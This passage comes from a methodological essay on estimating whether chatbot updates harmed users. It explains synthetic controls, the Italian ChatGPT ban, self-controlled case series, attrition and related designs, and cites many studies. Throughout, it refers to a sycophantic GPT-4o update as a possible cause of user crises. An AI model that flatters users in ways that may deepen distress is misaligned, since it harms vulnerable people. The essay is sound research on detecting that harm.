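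A good fit can also be a coincidence. With 50 donors and four months of data, some mix of donors will come close to almost any series. One check is to use a placebo date. When Abadie and colleagues moved reunification back to 1980, the synthetic control still tracked West Germany through the 1980s, and the gap opened only around 1990. Another check is to leave out each important donor in turn. The German estimate stayed negative whichever country they dropped.

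### Ranking the result against placebos

Even a good synthetic control will have some error after the event, so researchers need to know how large a gap chance could produce. They pretend that each donor in turn had the update, build a synthetic control for it from the other units, and measure the gap. Some donors' synthetic controls fit poorly even before the event, so Abadie's test divides the typical gap after the event by the typical gap before it. A chatbot with a gap of 1 before and 5 after scores 5, while one with a gap of 4 before and 6 after scores 1.5.

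The p-value is the share of all units, including the affected one, that score at least as high as the affected unit. With J donors there are J + 1 units, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1). With three donors, the p-value can't fall below 0.25, and with 10 rival chatbots as donors, it can't fall below 0.09, however much harm the update did. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 donors, but adding unsuitable donors to reach 19 can bias the estimate.

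*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) built its synthetic control from only three donor countries, Australia, India and New Zealand. After the platform offered AI writing help elsewhere, petitions there were longer and more complex than the synthetic control predicted, and did worse on the study's measures of success. Neither finding could have reached statistical significance in a ranking against only three countries. The study sensibly used the synthetic control to support a separate difference-in-differences analysis.

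The p-value is a true probability only if the unit that had the event was chosen at random. OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model in April 2025 was not randomly assigned, so it is safer to read the result as a ranking, such as "a larger jump than at any of ten rivals".

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy is a rare case of a country losing a chatbot while its neighbours kept it. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses a form of synthetic control to test whether Italians got round the ban. It draws on daily data from 25 EU countries for the three working weeks before the ban and the week after it. The method estimates patterns that the other countries share and how strongly Italy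 followed each one before the ban, then uses these to predict what Italy's figures would have been without the ban.

On the first working day of the ChatGPT ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, was 0.52 higher in Italy than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it averaged 0.21 higher over the week. The number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymous browsing network, was about 10% higher. Some Italians evidently kept their access to ChatGPT. If half of its Italian users kept access, a comparison of Italy with other countries would show only about half the effect of losing it.

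The same researchers also studied programmers, and their results changed a great deal between versions of the paper. In 2023 they reported that software releases by Italian developers who listed an organisation fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban. The full sample was just over 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France. The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), added Spain, covered more than 36,000 developers and used broader measures of output. It found no clear overall effect, and a rise in output among less experienced developers. Both versions studied the same ban, so the difference must come from the choice of people and outcomes.

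The choice of comparison countries is also open to dispute. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of Italian developers, compared them with developers in France or Portugal. Kreitmeir and Raschky admit that objective criteria for the choice are hard to find, though their results held when they left out each country in turn. In a synthetic control, a fixed rule sets each country's weight, but researchers still decide which countries go into the pool.

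These studies measured coding and attempts to get around the ban. The same design could use Italian hospital records, but it would estimate the effect of losing ChatGPT altogether four months after its launch, not the effect of changing versions.

### Possible donors for a chatbot update

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), which used other sections of an online forum as donors, lists the main conditions donors must meet: the event must not affect them, their weighted average must match the treated group before the event and then follow the path that group would have taken without it, and none of them may go through a major break of its own. Each of the obvious donors for a ChatGPT update fails at least one of these conditions.

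| Possible donors | Publicity about the update | Changes of their own | Users moving in or out | Similarity to ChatGPT's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chatbots | Probably raises complaints, but less | Frequent and often unannounced | Easy, and many people may use several | Fair for general chatbots, poor for companion apps |
| Countries where few people use ChatGPT | Weaker where the press covers it less | New health policies, local crises | Very little | Often poor |
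| ChatGPT users on another model | Much the same | OpenAI changes these models too | As easy as picking from a menu | Doubtful, because users chose the model |
| Other online communities | Strong in forums about AI | New rules and moderators | Easy, and people post in several | Depends on the topic |

As with reports about similar drugs, subtracting the rise in complaints about rival chatbots probably removes only part of the effect of publicity, which leaves the estimate too high. A scare that actually harmed the rivals' users would push the estimate down. In the invented example, B has a weight of 40%, so 5 extra crises at B in May would raise the prediction by 2 and lower the estimated effect by 2.

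People who switch products cause a different problem. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and 10 crises per million, and a million people whose rate is 30 per million leave ChatGPT for it. The rival's rate rises 18%, to 11.8 per million, although nobody's risk has changed. ChatGPT's rate would barely change, because it has 500 million users. Small rivals are therefore poor donors after an update that drives people away.

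**Countries with little use.** Hospital records cover everyone in a country, so people who switch chatbots stay in the data. But the countries least exposed to ChatGPT tend to be unlike those most exposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among the places where ChatGPT was unavailable. Even if researchers could get reliable self-harm rates for these countries, a weighted average of them would be a poor comparison for the United States.

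Users of another model are a possible comparison group. In April 2025, some ChatGPT subscribers were using o3 instead of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released o3 only eight days before the GPT-4o update, so there was almost no pre-update history to match. Developers who paid for a fixed version of GPT-4o had a longer history, but the people using their products might have had little in common with people who confided in ChatGPT.

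**Other online communities** are plentiful, which helps with the placebo ranking, but their trends often diverge for reasons unrelated to AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities where people seek practical information with 90 hobby communities, whose posts a chatbot could less easily replace. It then repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found differences as large as the effects that earlier studies had attributed to ChatGPT, which included falls of 8% to 25%.

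In one of their own results, posts in communities for casual curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's launch (p = 0.002). Drift could explain this fall, because these communities had already been shrinking by roughly 18% a year against the same controls. A synthetic control might do better by giving more weight to hobby communities that were also shrinking, provided they would have kept shrinking at the same rate. The study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which used three unrelated forums as controls, has the same problem.

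Researchers often have to choose between comparison units that closely resemble the treated one and units that the treatment is unlikely to have affected. Austria was the best match for West Germany, but its economy was also among the most likely to be affected by reunification. Restricting the donors to the most similar units can also worsen the fit. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) examined posts on X to which users had attached corrections. When the researchers limited the donors to posts whose proposed corrections had scored nearly as well as the published ones, the synthetic controls matched the corrected posts' earlier spread less closely.

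### When almost everyone has the update

OpenAI's April update reached ChatGPT users worldwide within about a day, so no country with many users can serve as an unexposed comparison group. Researchers can instead compare places where people used ChatGPT more with places where they used it less. If the update caused harm, harm should have risen most where people used ChatGPT most.

Suppose that 10% of people use ChatGPT in one region, 20% in another and 40% in a third. After an update, monthly crises rise by 3, 4 and 6 per million residents. The rise is larger by 1 for every 10 extra percentage points of use, so it would be 2 in a region with no users and 12 in a region where everyone used ChatGPT. The rise of 2 is the estimate of what would have happened without the update, and the difference of 10 is the estimated number of extra monthly crises per million users.

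This calculation assumes that the update affects users equally in every region and that no other influence on the outcome increases with use. Publicity could easily break the second assumption, because news about ChatGPT matters most to people who use it. If the stories prompted more complaints in proportion to the number of users, a harmless update would produce the same figures as a harmful one. Hospital visits are again a more reliable measure than complaints. Regions with many users may also be younger or more urban, so researchers should check whether harm was already rising faster there before the update.

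*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used both a synthetic control and differences in intensity to study ChatGPT's launch. The outcome was word use in 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts. ChatGPT uses certain words, such as "delve", unusually often. For each of these words, the researchers built a synthetic control from other words with a similar history of use. They matched words by history rather than meaning because people who picked up "delve" from ChatGPT might also have changed how often they said its synonyms.

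In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's launch (95% interval 22% to 63%). The placebo p-value was 0.010. A placebo ranking needs around 100 donors to produce a p-value that low, and it is easier to find that many words than that many rival chatbots. The pattern across 3,535 words is even more persuasive. Use accelerated most for the words ChatGPT favoured most strongly, and the top 1% gained about seven times as fast as the average word. A general change in how podcasters talk would be unlikely to follow ChatGPT's preferences so closely.

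A similar gradient in harm would be good evidence that an update was the cause. For instance, self-harm visits might rise most in regions with the most ChatGPT users and, within those regions, in the age groups that use it heavily. But the effect would have to be large to be visible, because people who don't use ChatGPT would dilute it.

### Two methods with looser requirements

A synthetic control fails if the updated chatbot has a higher rate of harm than every donor. Bayesian structural time series and synthetic difference-in-differences can handle this case.

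A Bayesian structural time series model predicts the outcome from its own past and from the donors together:

outcome = trend + seasonal pattern + β₁ × donor 1 + β₂ × donor 2 + … + error

The trend can change gradually instead of following a straight line. The coefficients β need not add up to one and can be negative, so a donor with half the updated chatbot's rate might get a coefficient of 2. Donors can even be in different units, such as Google searches for a topic. Researchers usually start by assuming that most donors are irrelevant, then average over many combinations of them to avoid relying on coincidental correlations. They fit the model to data from before the update and use it to predict what would have happened without the update. Comparing this prediction with what did happen gives a range of probable effects, such as a 95% probability that the update added between 2 and 9 crises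 a day.

This flexibility lets the model extrapolate beyond the data, which an ordinary synthetic control cannot do. If the donors predict the outcome poorly, the model relies mostly on the outcome's own trend and becomes an interrupted time series. The model still assumes that the update did not affect the donors and that their relationship with the outcome would have stayed the same without it.

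Synthetic difference-in-differences keeps the non-negative weights that add up to one, but the weighted donors only have to move in parallel with the updated chatbot. They can stay at a different level. The method also weights the earlier periods, giving more weight to those in which the donors were most like they are after the update. The estimate is

effect = (updated chatbot after − weighted average before) − (weighted donors after − their weighted average before)

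Suppose the updated chatbot has 40, 42, 44 and 46 crises per million in the four months before an update and 55 in the month after. A weighted average of the donors is 10, 12, 14 and 16 in the same four months and 18 in the month after. An ordinary synthetic control would be 30 too low in every month before the update. With equal weights on the four earlier months, synthetic difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of (55 − 43) − (18 − 13) = 7 crises per million.

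Ordinary difference-in-differences requires the plain average of the donors to run parallel, whereas this method uses a weighted average chosen to do so. An outside influence that raises every rate by the same percentage would still bias the estimate, as in the example of subscribers and free users. If whatever raised the donors' rate by 12.5%, from 16 to 18, also raised the updated chatbot's rate by 12.5%, the true effect would be 3.25 instead of 7. Abadie similarly notes that poorer countries may grow at different rates from richer ones, so a good comparison sometimes has to match the level as well as the trend.

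### The data required

All of these methods need a long series of data from before the update. A synthetic control that has matched ChatGPT through two years of rises and falls is more likely to be affected by the same underlying causes than one that matched it for a month. But very old data can mislead, because a chatbot from 2023 had different users and abilities. If the relationship between units may have changed, Abadie suggests giving more weight to recent periods.

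The outcome must also be measured the same way for every donor throughout the study. If one company improves its detection of suicidal messages in March, its recorded rate will jump even if its users haven't changed. Researchers need a dated history of each donor's model updates, safety rules, outages, price changes and heavy news coverage, so that they can leave out donors with disruptions of their own. They need rates instead of raw counts because products differ so much in size. Comparisons by intensity also require data on how much each region or age group used the product before the update.

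Because the weights depend only on data from before the update, researchers can publish them before anyone has seen the results. A company could publish them on the day it releases an update, so that nobody could suspect it of trying different donors until the estimated harm disappeared.

### Reddit users who took up an AI companion

Researchers can also build a comparison group from individual people. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did this for users of the companion app Replika. They looked for Reddit users who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep" on the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025. They treated each person's first post or comment on any Replika forum as the date of adoption, and collected everything the person posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

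The researchers compared these Replika users with three other groups: members of forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, members of forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted on r/aww or r/movies but not about AI. They used a statistical model to estimate each person's probability of being a Replika user, called a propensity score, from how often the person posted, the words they used and how much distress their earlier posts expressed. They then sorted people into bands with similar scores and compared them within each band. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice assistant group and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of the other two groups.

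Classifiers then estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed various kinds of distress. The table gives the change among Replika users minus the change in each comparison group, in percentage points.

| Language in posts | Against chatbot forums | Against voice assistant forums | Against r/aww and r/movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
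| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

The consistency across three quite different groups is a strength, but the result for loneliness depends heavily on changes in the comparison groups. On the study's scale of change, loneliness hardly moved among Replika users (+0.03) and fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Replika caused the difference only if its users would otherwise have become less lonely too. A second analysis, which compared the groups within each band, also found more suicidal and lonely language among Replika users, but 20% less anxious language than in the voice assistant group.

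Matching makes people alike only in what researchers can observe. Someone whose partner has just left may download a companion app that week and write about loneliness for months. Their posts from the previous year might look like those of a person in a stable relationship, so the matching would miss the cause of both the download and the distress. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such events could explain some of the changes and that their study cannot establish causality.

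The date of adoption is also uncertain, because people may use an app for months before they post about it. This matters especially for Replika, because the study period includes February 2023, when the company removed erotic roleplay and posting on the Replika forums quadrupled. Some longtime users probably wrote their first post in protest, and the study would have counted their distress about the change as an effect of starting to use a companion.

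Even a perfect version of this study would estimate the effect of taking up a companion, not of an update. If every version made users equally lonelier, adoption would be harmful but an update would make no difference. To study the April 2025 update, researchers could instead match people who were already posting about ChatGPT with similar users of rival chatbots, and compare both groups' posts before and after 24 April. Few people would mention which model they used or how often, so the company's own records would be much more useful.

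## Following the same users while the user base changes

The rate of harm among a chatbot's users can rise because different people are using it. Suppose 10% of users are at high risk, with 20 crises a month per 10,000 people, and the other 90% have 1 per 10,000. The average is (0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × 1) = 2.9 per 10,000. If the high-risk share doubles to 20%, the average becomes (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 1) = 4.8. The rate has risen by 66%, although nobody's own risk has changed.

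### Standardising to a fixed population

Standardisation removes this composition shift by holding the mix of users constant. The analyst calculates a rate for each kind of user in each month, then averages the rates using the same shares every month. In the last column below, the low-risk users' rate also doubles.

| | Before | After: only the mix changes | After: the mix changes and low-risk users' rate doubles |
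|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of users | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Crises per 10,000 high-risk users | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Crises per 10,000 low-risk users | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary average | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Average with the original 10/90 mix | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

When only the mix of users changes, the standardised rate stays at 2.9. When the rate among low-risk users also doubles, the ordinary average rises by 93%. The standardised rate rises by 31%, which is the increase the original population would have had.

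This works only if the company has recorded the trait that makes users high-risk. It may know users' ages but not whether they have ever had a psychotic episode. If the share of high-risk users doubles within every age group, each group's rate goes from 2.9 to 4.8, and standardising by age removes none of the 66% rise.

Standardising can also hide real harm if the update changed the trait. Suppose the high-risk users in the middle column are heavy users, and the update turned a tenth of all users from light users into heavy ones, raising their risk from 1 to 20 per 10,000. The update then caused the 1.9 extra crises per 10,000, yet the standardised rate is still 2.9. Analysts should therefore classify people by how they used the chatbot before the update. Newcomers have no such history, so the surest way to keep them from distorting the result is to follow people who already used the chatbot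 before the update.

### New arrivals at Copilot and WildChat

A user population can change considerably even if individual users barely change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024, starting with what was probably each person's first conversation. For comparison, they randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day of that period.

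Across the population, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals changed much less. Their sentences grew 6% to 10% longer over their time with Copilot, while the corresponding population changes were about three times as large. Conversations became longer across the population, but people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days sent fewer messages per conversation over time.

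New users explain the gap. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, those who started later behaved differently from those who started earlier, in ways that matched the population's trends. An analyst looking only at the daily averages could have concluded that Copilot was changing its users' habits.

The study probably exaggerates how fast an ordinary user base turns over, because Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024. Almost everyone left in their population had arrived since April. They also measured habits rather than harm. Average habits can stay steady while a few people get much worse, and they acknowledge that users may have changed in different directions.

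The researchers repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Changes within users were again usually much smaller than changes across the population. But WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so someone who moves from home wifi to a phone network looks like a new user, and a family sharing one connection looks like a single user whose interests keep changing. Even after the researchers removed addresses that looked shared, the collection had 1.8 million addresses for 2.5 million conversations, though the main analysis used only the conversations from before September 2024. The Copilot data identify users more reliably because they use account logins and cookies.

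Other work suggests that WildChat's user groups differ greatly. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted users by when they first appeared and how much they wrote. They trained language models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. On average, these models lost 88% of comparisons with models trained on prompts from the group being tested.

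### Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Following the same users through a model change excludes newcomers, but it creates a new problem if users choose when to switch. WildChat offered GPT-3.5 from the start and added GPT-4 about six months later, in October 2023. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) identified 246 users who had more than three conversations with each model.

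WildChat's users generally settled into two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five conversations. Zhu and colleagues measured how much phrasing differed between conversations for users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The distance among a user's last few GPT-3.5 conversations was typically close to zero. The distance from those conversations to the user's first few with GPT-4 centred between 0.1 and 0.2, about as much variation as a new user shows. The researchers concluded that switching to a new model may lead users to explore different phrasings again.

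The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion. Two conversations from a person's last five with GPT-3.5 are on average two places apart in the sequence, while a conversation from those five and one from the first five with GPT-4 are on average five places apart. People's phrasing drifts over time, so the conversations further apart would differ more even if the person had not switched models. Comparing two successive sets of GPT-3.5 conversations would have shown how much difference to expect from drift alone.

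The switchers' choice of date matters more for a study of harm. Someone might have tried GPT-4 because they had a new kind of task or were dissatisfied with GPT-3.5, and either could change how they wrote. Similarly, a person might try a new model during a sleepless week. If they then had a crisis, a before-and-after comparison would make the model look responsible. And if people do explore again after a switch, their first days with a new version don't reliably show how they will use it later.

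### Comparing each affected person with themselves

Vaccine researchers often need to know whether an injection causes a rare reaction when vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in many ways. They developed the self-controlled case series for this purpose. *Core Concepts*, a review of such methods by Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), describes the design, which normally includes only people who had the outcome. Researchers then check whether each person's event happened during exposure or at another time.

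Suppose a group of users has a new version of a chatbot for 3 days of a 30-day month and the old version for the other 27. Sixty-six of them have a crisis that month, 12 during the exposed days and 54 during the rest. That is 4 crises a day against 2, a rate ratio of 2. Whitaker, Ghebremichael Weldeselassie and Farrington (2026), in *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies*, give the formula for this simple case:

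rate ratio = (N₁ ÷ N₀) × (b − d) ÷ d = (12 ÷ 54) × (27 ÷ 3) = 2

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of events in exposed and unexposed time, b is the length of the whole period, and d is the length of the exposed part. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.7.

Fixed traits drop out of this calculation. In the standard model, which *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series, case-crossover design* sets out, each person has their own baseline rate, and exposure multiplies it. If someone has one crisis in the month and the true ratio is 2, the probability that it falls on an exposed day is

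(3 × baseline × 2) ÷ (3 × baseline × 2 + 27 × baseline) = 6 ÷ 33 = 18%

The baseline risk appears in every term, so it cancels. If a person with a history of psychosis and 20 times the average risk has a crisis, the probability that it falls on an exposed day is 18%, the same as for everyone else. This holds even if nobody recorded the person's history. If the update had no effect, the probability would be 3 in 30, or 10%. Doubling the share of high-risk users produces more crises but does not change the proportion expected to fall on exposed days.

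The analyst has to count each person's days only from when they joined. Otherwise, if thousands of people signed up on the day of an update, the days before they joined would look like a long stretch without crises.

The result is a ratio, so it doesn't show how common the harm is. In the example, about 6 of the 66 crises are extra. Whether that is alarming depends on whether the group has 10,000 users or 10 million, and the group's size can't be determined from the case series alone.

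### When everyone has the update on the same days

Comparing users with themselves doesn't control for things that change over time. If every user had the new version on the same 3 days, a holiday weekend or a frightening news story on those days could also have doubled the number of crises. Adding a separate effect for each calendar day to the statistical model doesn't solve this, because when everyone is exposed on the same days, the effect of the version is mathematically indistinguishable from the effect of those dates.

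The self-controlled case series then has no advantage over an interrupted time series in separating the update's effect from the effects of other events. *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings* cites a similar criticism of the case-crossover, a related design that starts from each outcome and looks back at exposure. The criticism is that case-crossover methods are either biased or a restricted form of a more flexible method, such as time series regression.

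Bots and colleagues say the danger is greatest when all the exposed time comes either after or before all the unexposed time. The rollback of the April 2025 update helps a little because it provides unexposed days on both sides. A steady upward trend would then largely cancel out, but an event on the same weekend would not.

Staggered exposure solves the problem. In the next example, two groups would each have 10 crises on an ordinary weekend. The new version doubles the risk, and a news story raises everyone's risk by 50% on the first weekend only.

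| Crises | First weekend | Second weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 (new version) | 10 (old version) |
| Group B | 15 (old version) | 20 (new version) |

Group A's crises are 3 times as frequent with the new version, and group B's are 1.33 times as frequent. The news story inflated the first ratio and shrank the second by the same factor, so multiplying the two and taking the square root gives the true ratio of 2. OpenAI's April 2025 rollout took one day, so it had very little staggering of this kind.

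People who never received the update can also be used to estimate how much crisis rates changed over time for other reasons. For example, a holdback group might have 63 crises that month, 9 in the 3 days when everyone else had the new version and 54 in the other 27. Their daily rate would then be 1.5 times as high in those 3 days, which cannot be the update's effect. Dividing the updated users' ratio of 2 by 1.5 gives an estimated effect of 1.33, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.4, so the 129 crises in the two groups are far too few to show whether the update had an effect. Bots and colleagues recommend including such unexposed cases when the risk of the outcome varies over time. The calculation is a difference-in-differences with division instead of subtraction, and it assumes that the other reasons changed both groups' rates by the same proportion.

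### Slow harms and interrupted exposure

The design works well for sudden events that soon follow a brief exposure, such as a seizure after a vaccination, but poorly for a delusion that grows over weeks. If 4 of the 6 extra crises in the first example had come a week or two after the rollback, the count would have been 8 in the exposed days and 58 in the others. The ratio would drop from 2 to 1.24, even though the update did the same amount of harm. Extending the exposed period to three weeks would include the late crises, but also everything else that happened during those weeks.

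*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is some evidence that the slow pattern is common. In its 185 reports of harm, people had used chatbots for a median of 12 months. That figure is the length of use, not the time from a harmful exposure to a crisis, so a person could have used a chatbot safely for eleven months and deteriorated within days of an update. Most of the harms began between April and September 2025. The paper mentions OpenAI's sycophantic update and the introduction of memory across chats that April, but adds that growing use of chatbots could explain the timing.

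A crisis can also change whether someone is exposed. A user who goes to hospital on 20 April may not open ChatGPT on the 25th, and so never uses the new version. Whitaker and colleagues calculate the resulting bias for a harmless exposure with an assumed 10-day risk period and 100 days of observation. If everyone who has an event in the 10 days before their planned exposure misses that exposure, they drop out of the comparison. The remaining people have too few events in their unexposed time, and the ratio comes out at 1.125 instead of 1. Observing people for 400 days would reduce the error to under 3%. If the exposure is delayed but still falls within the observation period, there is no bias.

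For a chatbot, the simplest remedy is to define exposure as the version the company had assigned to a person's account that day, whether or not the person logged in, because a crisis cannot change that assignment. Deaths need more care because they also end observation. *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures* (Ghebremichael‐Weldeselassie, Jabagi and colleagues, 2022) adapted the design for such cases to study heart problems after Covid-19 vaccination in France.

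Publicity can still bias the comparison when the outcome is a complaint. Comparing people with themselves accounts for how readily each person complains in general, but not for a greater readiness to report what happened on one notorious weekend. Bots and colleagues describe an equivalent problem for vaccines, which will look more dangerous than they are if doctors are more likely to record events that come soon after an injection.

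### Users who leave

Some people quit after an update, and those who remain may differ from those who left. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are distressed. An update makes the chatbot duller, and half of the contented users leave while all of the distressed ones stay. The share of users who are distressed rises from 10% to 18%, although nobody feels worse.

Following only the people who stay avoids this error but can lead to the opposite one. If an update distresses 40 people and 30 of them quit, a study of continuing users will find only 10 of the 40. The company therefore has to trace the people who left.

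In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the app. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it (odds ratio 1.95). A second survey of only current users would therefore have found a more heavily involved group, even if no one had become more involved.

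Separately, 743 people did not answer the second survey. Zhang and colleagues included a statistical correction for this in their models of later engagement. It suggests that people who answered were more engaged with chatbots than their recorded traits would predict. Such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who did not respond.

### When distress leads to use

Unhappy people may turn to chatbots, so heavy use and distress can occur together even if the chatbot is harmless. Many studies measure both at a single point in time. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that these studies repeatedly link chatbot use with loneliness, social anxiety and depression, but do not show which came first.

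Surveying the same users twice does not always show whether use harmed them. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who remained heavily engaged had lower well-being a year later. Engagement at the start had no clear direct association with later well-being. The association was indirect, through engagement at the second survey, which the researchers measured at the same time as well-being. People whose lives had gone badly during the year might have talked to the app more as a result.

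*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) offers some support for this causal direction. The researchers asked 114 adults why they used AI, then surveyed them again a year later. People with stronger motives of any kind, including escape from their problems, later reported more problematic use, such as use they found hard to control. This was especially true of people who turned to AI to manage their feelings. But the study measured problematic use only at the second survey, so some participants may already have had the problem at the first. Loneliness and mental health at the start did not reliably predict problematic use, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest link.

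Reverse causation can badly distort a self-controlled study that counts a day as exposed whenever the person used the chatbot. Suppose someone opens it on 30% of ordinary days, but on 60% of the days when they have a crisis for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Crises will then be 3.5 times as frequent on days when they use the chatbot as on days when they don't. Using the assigned version as the exposure avoids this too, because feeling worse does not change which version the company provides.

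If users choose their own version, researchers can at least check for signs that earlier harm influenced the choice. *Active Safety Surveillance Using Real‐World Evidence (ASSURE) Implementation*, a protocol for studying drug safety, compares the 30 days before an exposure with the 30 days after. If the outcome was already elevated beforehand, the researchers are not allowed to see the main result. Researchers can also swap the roles of exposure and outcome. *Two assumptions of the prior event rate ratio approach for controlling confounding* (Cheung, Ma and Mackenzie, 2024) uses this method to test whether pneumonia affected when 12,901 Gambian infants were vaccinated. In the two weeks after an illness, vaccination was 1.14 times as frequent as usual (interval 0.89 to 1.46), which is not a clear effect. A chatbot company could use the same method to test whether people are more likely to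 switch models just after a crisis.

### Regression to the mean

If a company follows its most distressed users through an update, many of them will improve whatever the company does, because it picked them at a bad moment. This is regression to the mean, which also biased the time series analysis of Oregon's insurance lottery.

For example, suppose users average 5 points on a depression questionnaire, and the company selects people who scored 15 in the week before an update. If 60% of the gap between their score and the average usually persists after a month, they would then average 5 + (0.6 × 10) = 11 without any update. An update that makes them 2 points worse brings them to 13, which looks like a 2-point improvement. Selecting people with unusually low scores could make a helpful update look harmful.

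The remedy is a comparison group chosen by the same rule. If the scores of equally distressed users fall to 11 on the old version but only to 13 on the new one, the harm is the 2-point difference. Selecting people on their average over several months also helps, because one bad week then has less effect on who is selected.

### An emulated trial of AI use and depression

Researchers have tried to address several of these problems at once in a study of AI use and depression. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, an earlier survey of 20,847 people by the same team, found that daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey measured use and mood at the same time, so it could not establish which came first.

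Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) next ran a target trial emulation in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*. Researchers using this method specify the randomised trial they would like to run and imitate it with existing data, usually by weighting participants to make the groups similar in their recorded traits. The study began with 19,099 adults, including 2,862 who used generative AI at least several times a week. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 (16.3%) returned for follow-up.

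The outcome was the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Frequent users' scores changed by 0.18 points less than other people's, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to 0.59. On its face, this rules out an average worsening of more than about 0.6 points. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as saying that confounding may explain the earlier associations, and that they cannot rule out substantial effects in a very small group. If AI use had raised the scores of 1% of frequent users by 10 points, the average would have risen by only 0.1 points.

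Losing 84% of the sample makes the result less precise and less reliable. If frequent users returned at the average rate, only about 470 of them were left at follow-up. A more serious problem is that people who became depressed may have been less likely to answer. If 100 of 1,000 frequent users got worse by 6 points and the others stayed the same, the true average rise would be 0.6 points. But if 16% of the stable users returned and only 8% of those who got worse did, the average rise among those who returned would be about 0.3 points, or about half the true rise. Weighting by baseline answers cannot correct this if the depression began afterwards.

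Even with perfect follow-up, the study could not have tested a model update. Its surveys ran from 18 June 2024 to 8 January 2025, ending more than three months before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It also compared people by how often they used AI rather than by model version, and frequent and occasional ChatGPT users would usually have had the same default model on any given day. Even if AI use was harmless on average over those months, a later version could still be dangerous.

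### Records that follow a person

To follow the same users through an update, researchers need records that stay attached to each person:

- an identifier that survives a change of phone or network, such as an account, with some way to spot shared and duplicate accounts
- the dates when each person joined and left
- the version assigned to the account at each hour, separately from whether the person used it
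- the date on which each crisis began, from a source that does not depend on the person still using the product
- traits and habits from several months before the update, for standardising and for choosing whom to follow
- the same information for people who had crises without ever receiving the update

A company that cannot reach everyone who quit can put extra effort into finding a random sample of them. If 10,000 people leave, the company will learn far more about the whole group by tracing 450 of a random 500 than from the 1,000 who happen to answer an email.

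## Measuring harm at scale and getting access to the records

A company that can track every user before and after an update still has to decide what to count as harm. The measures that are quickest to collect tend to be the least direct.

| Measure | How close it is to harm | How soon it arrives | Whether it can be tied to a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged by a classifier | Distant: it detects what people write | Hours or days | Yes, from the company's records |
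| Surveys | Closer: people describe their mood, sleep or beliefs | Days or weeks | Yes, if the company links answers to accounts |
| Emergency visits | Very close, but most distress never reaches a hospital | Days to months | Only by linking hospital and company records |
| Deaths | The gravest harm | Often months, where there is an inquest | Only by linkage, and a death may follow months of use |

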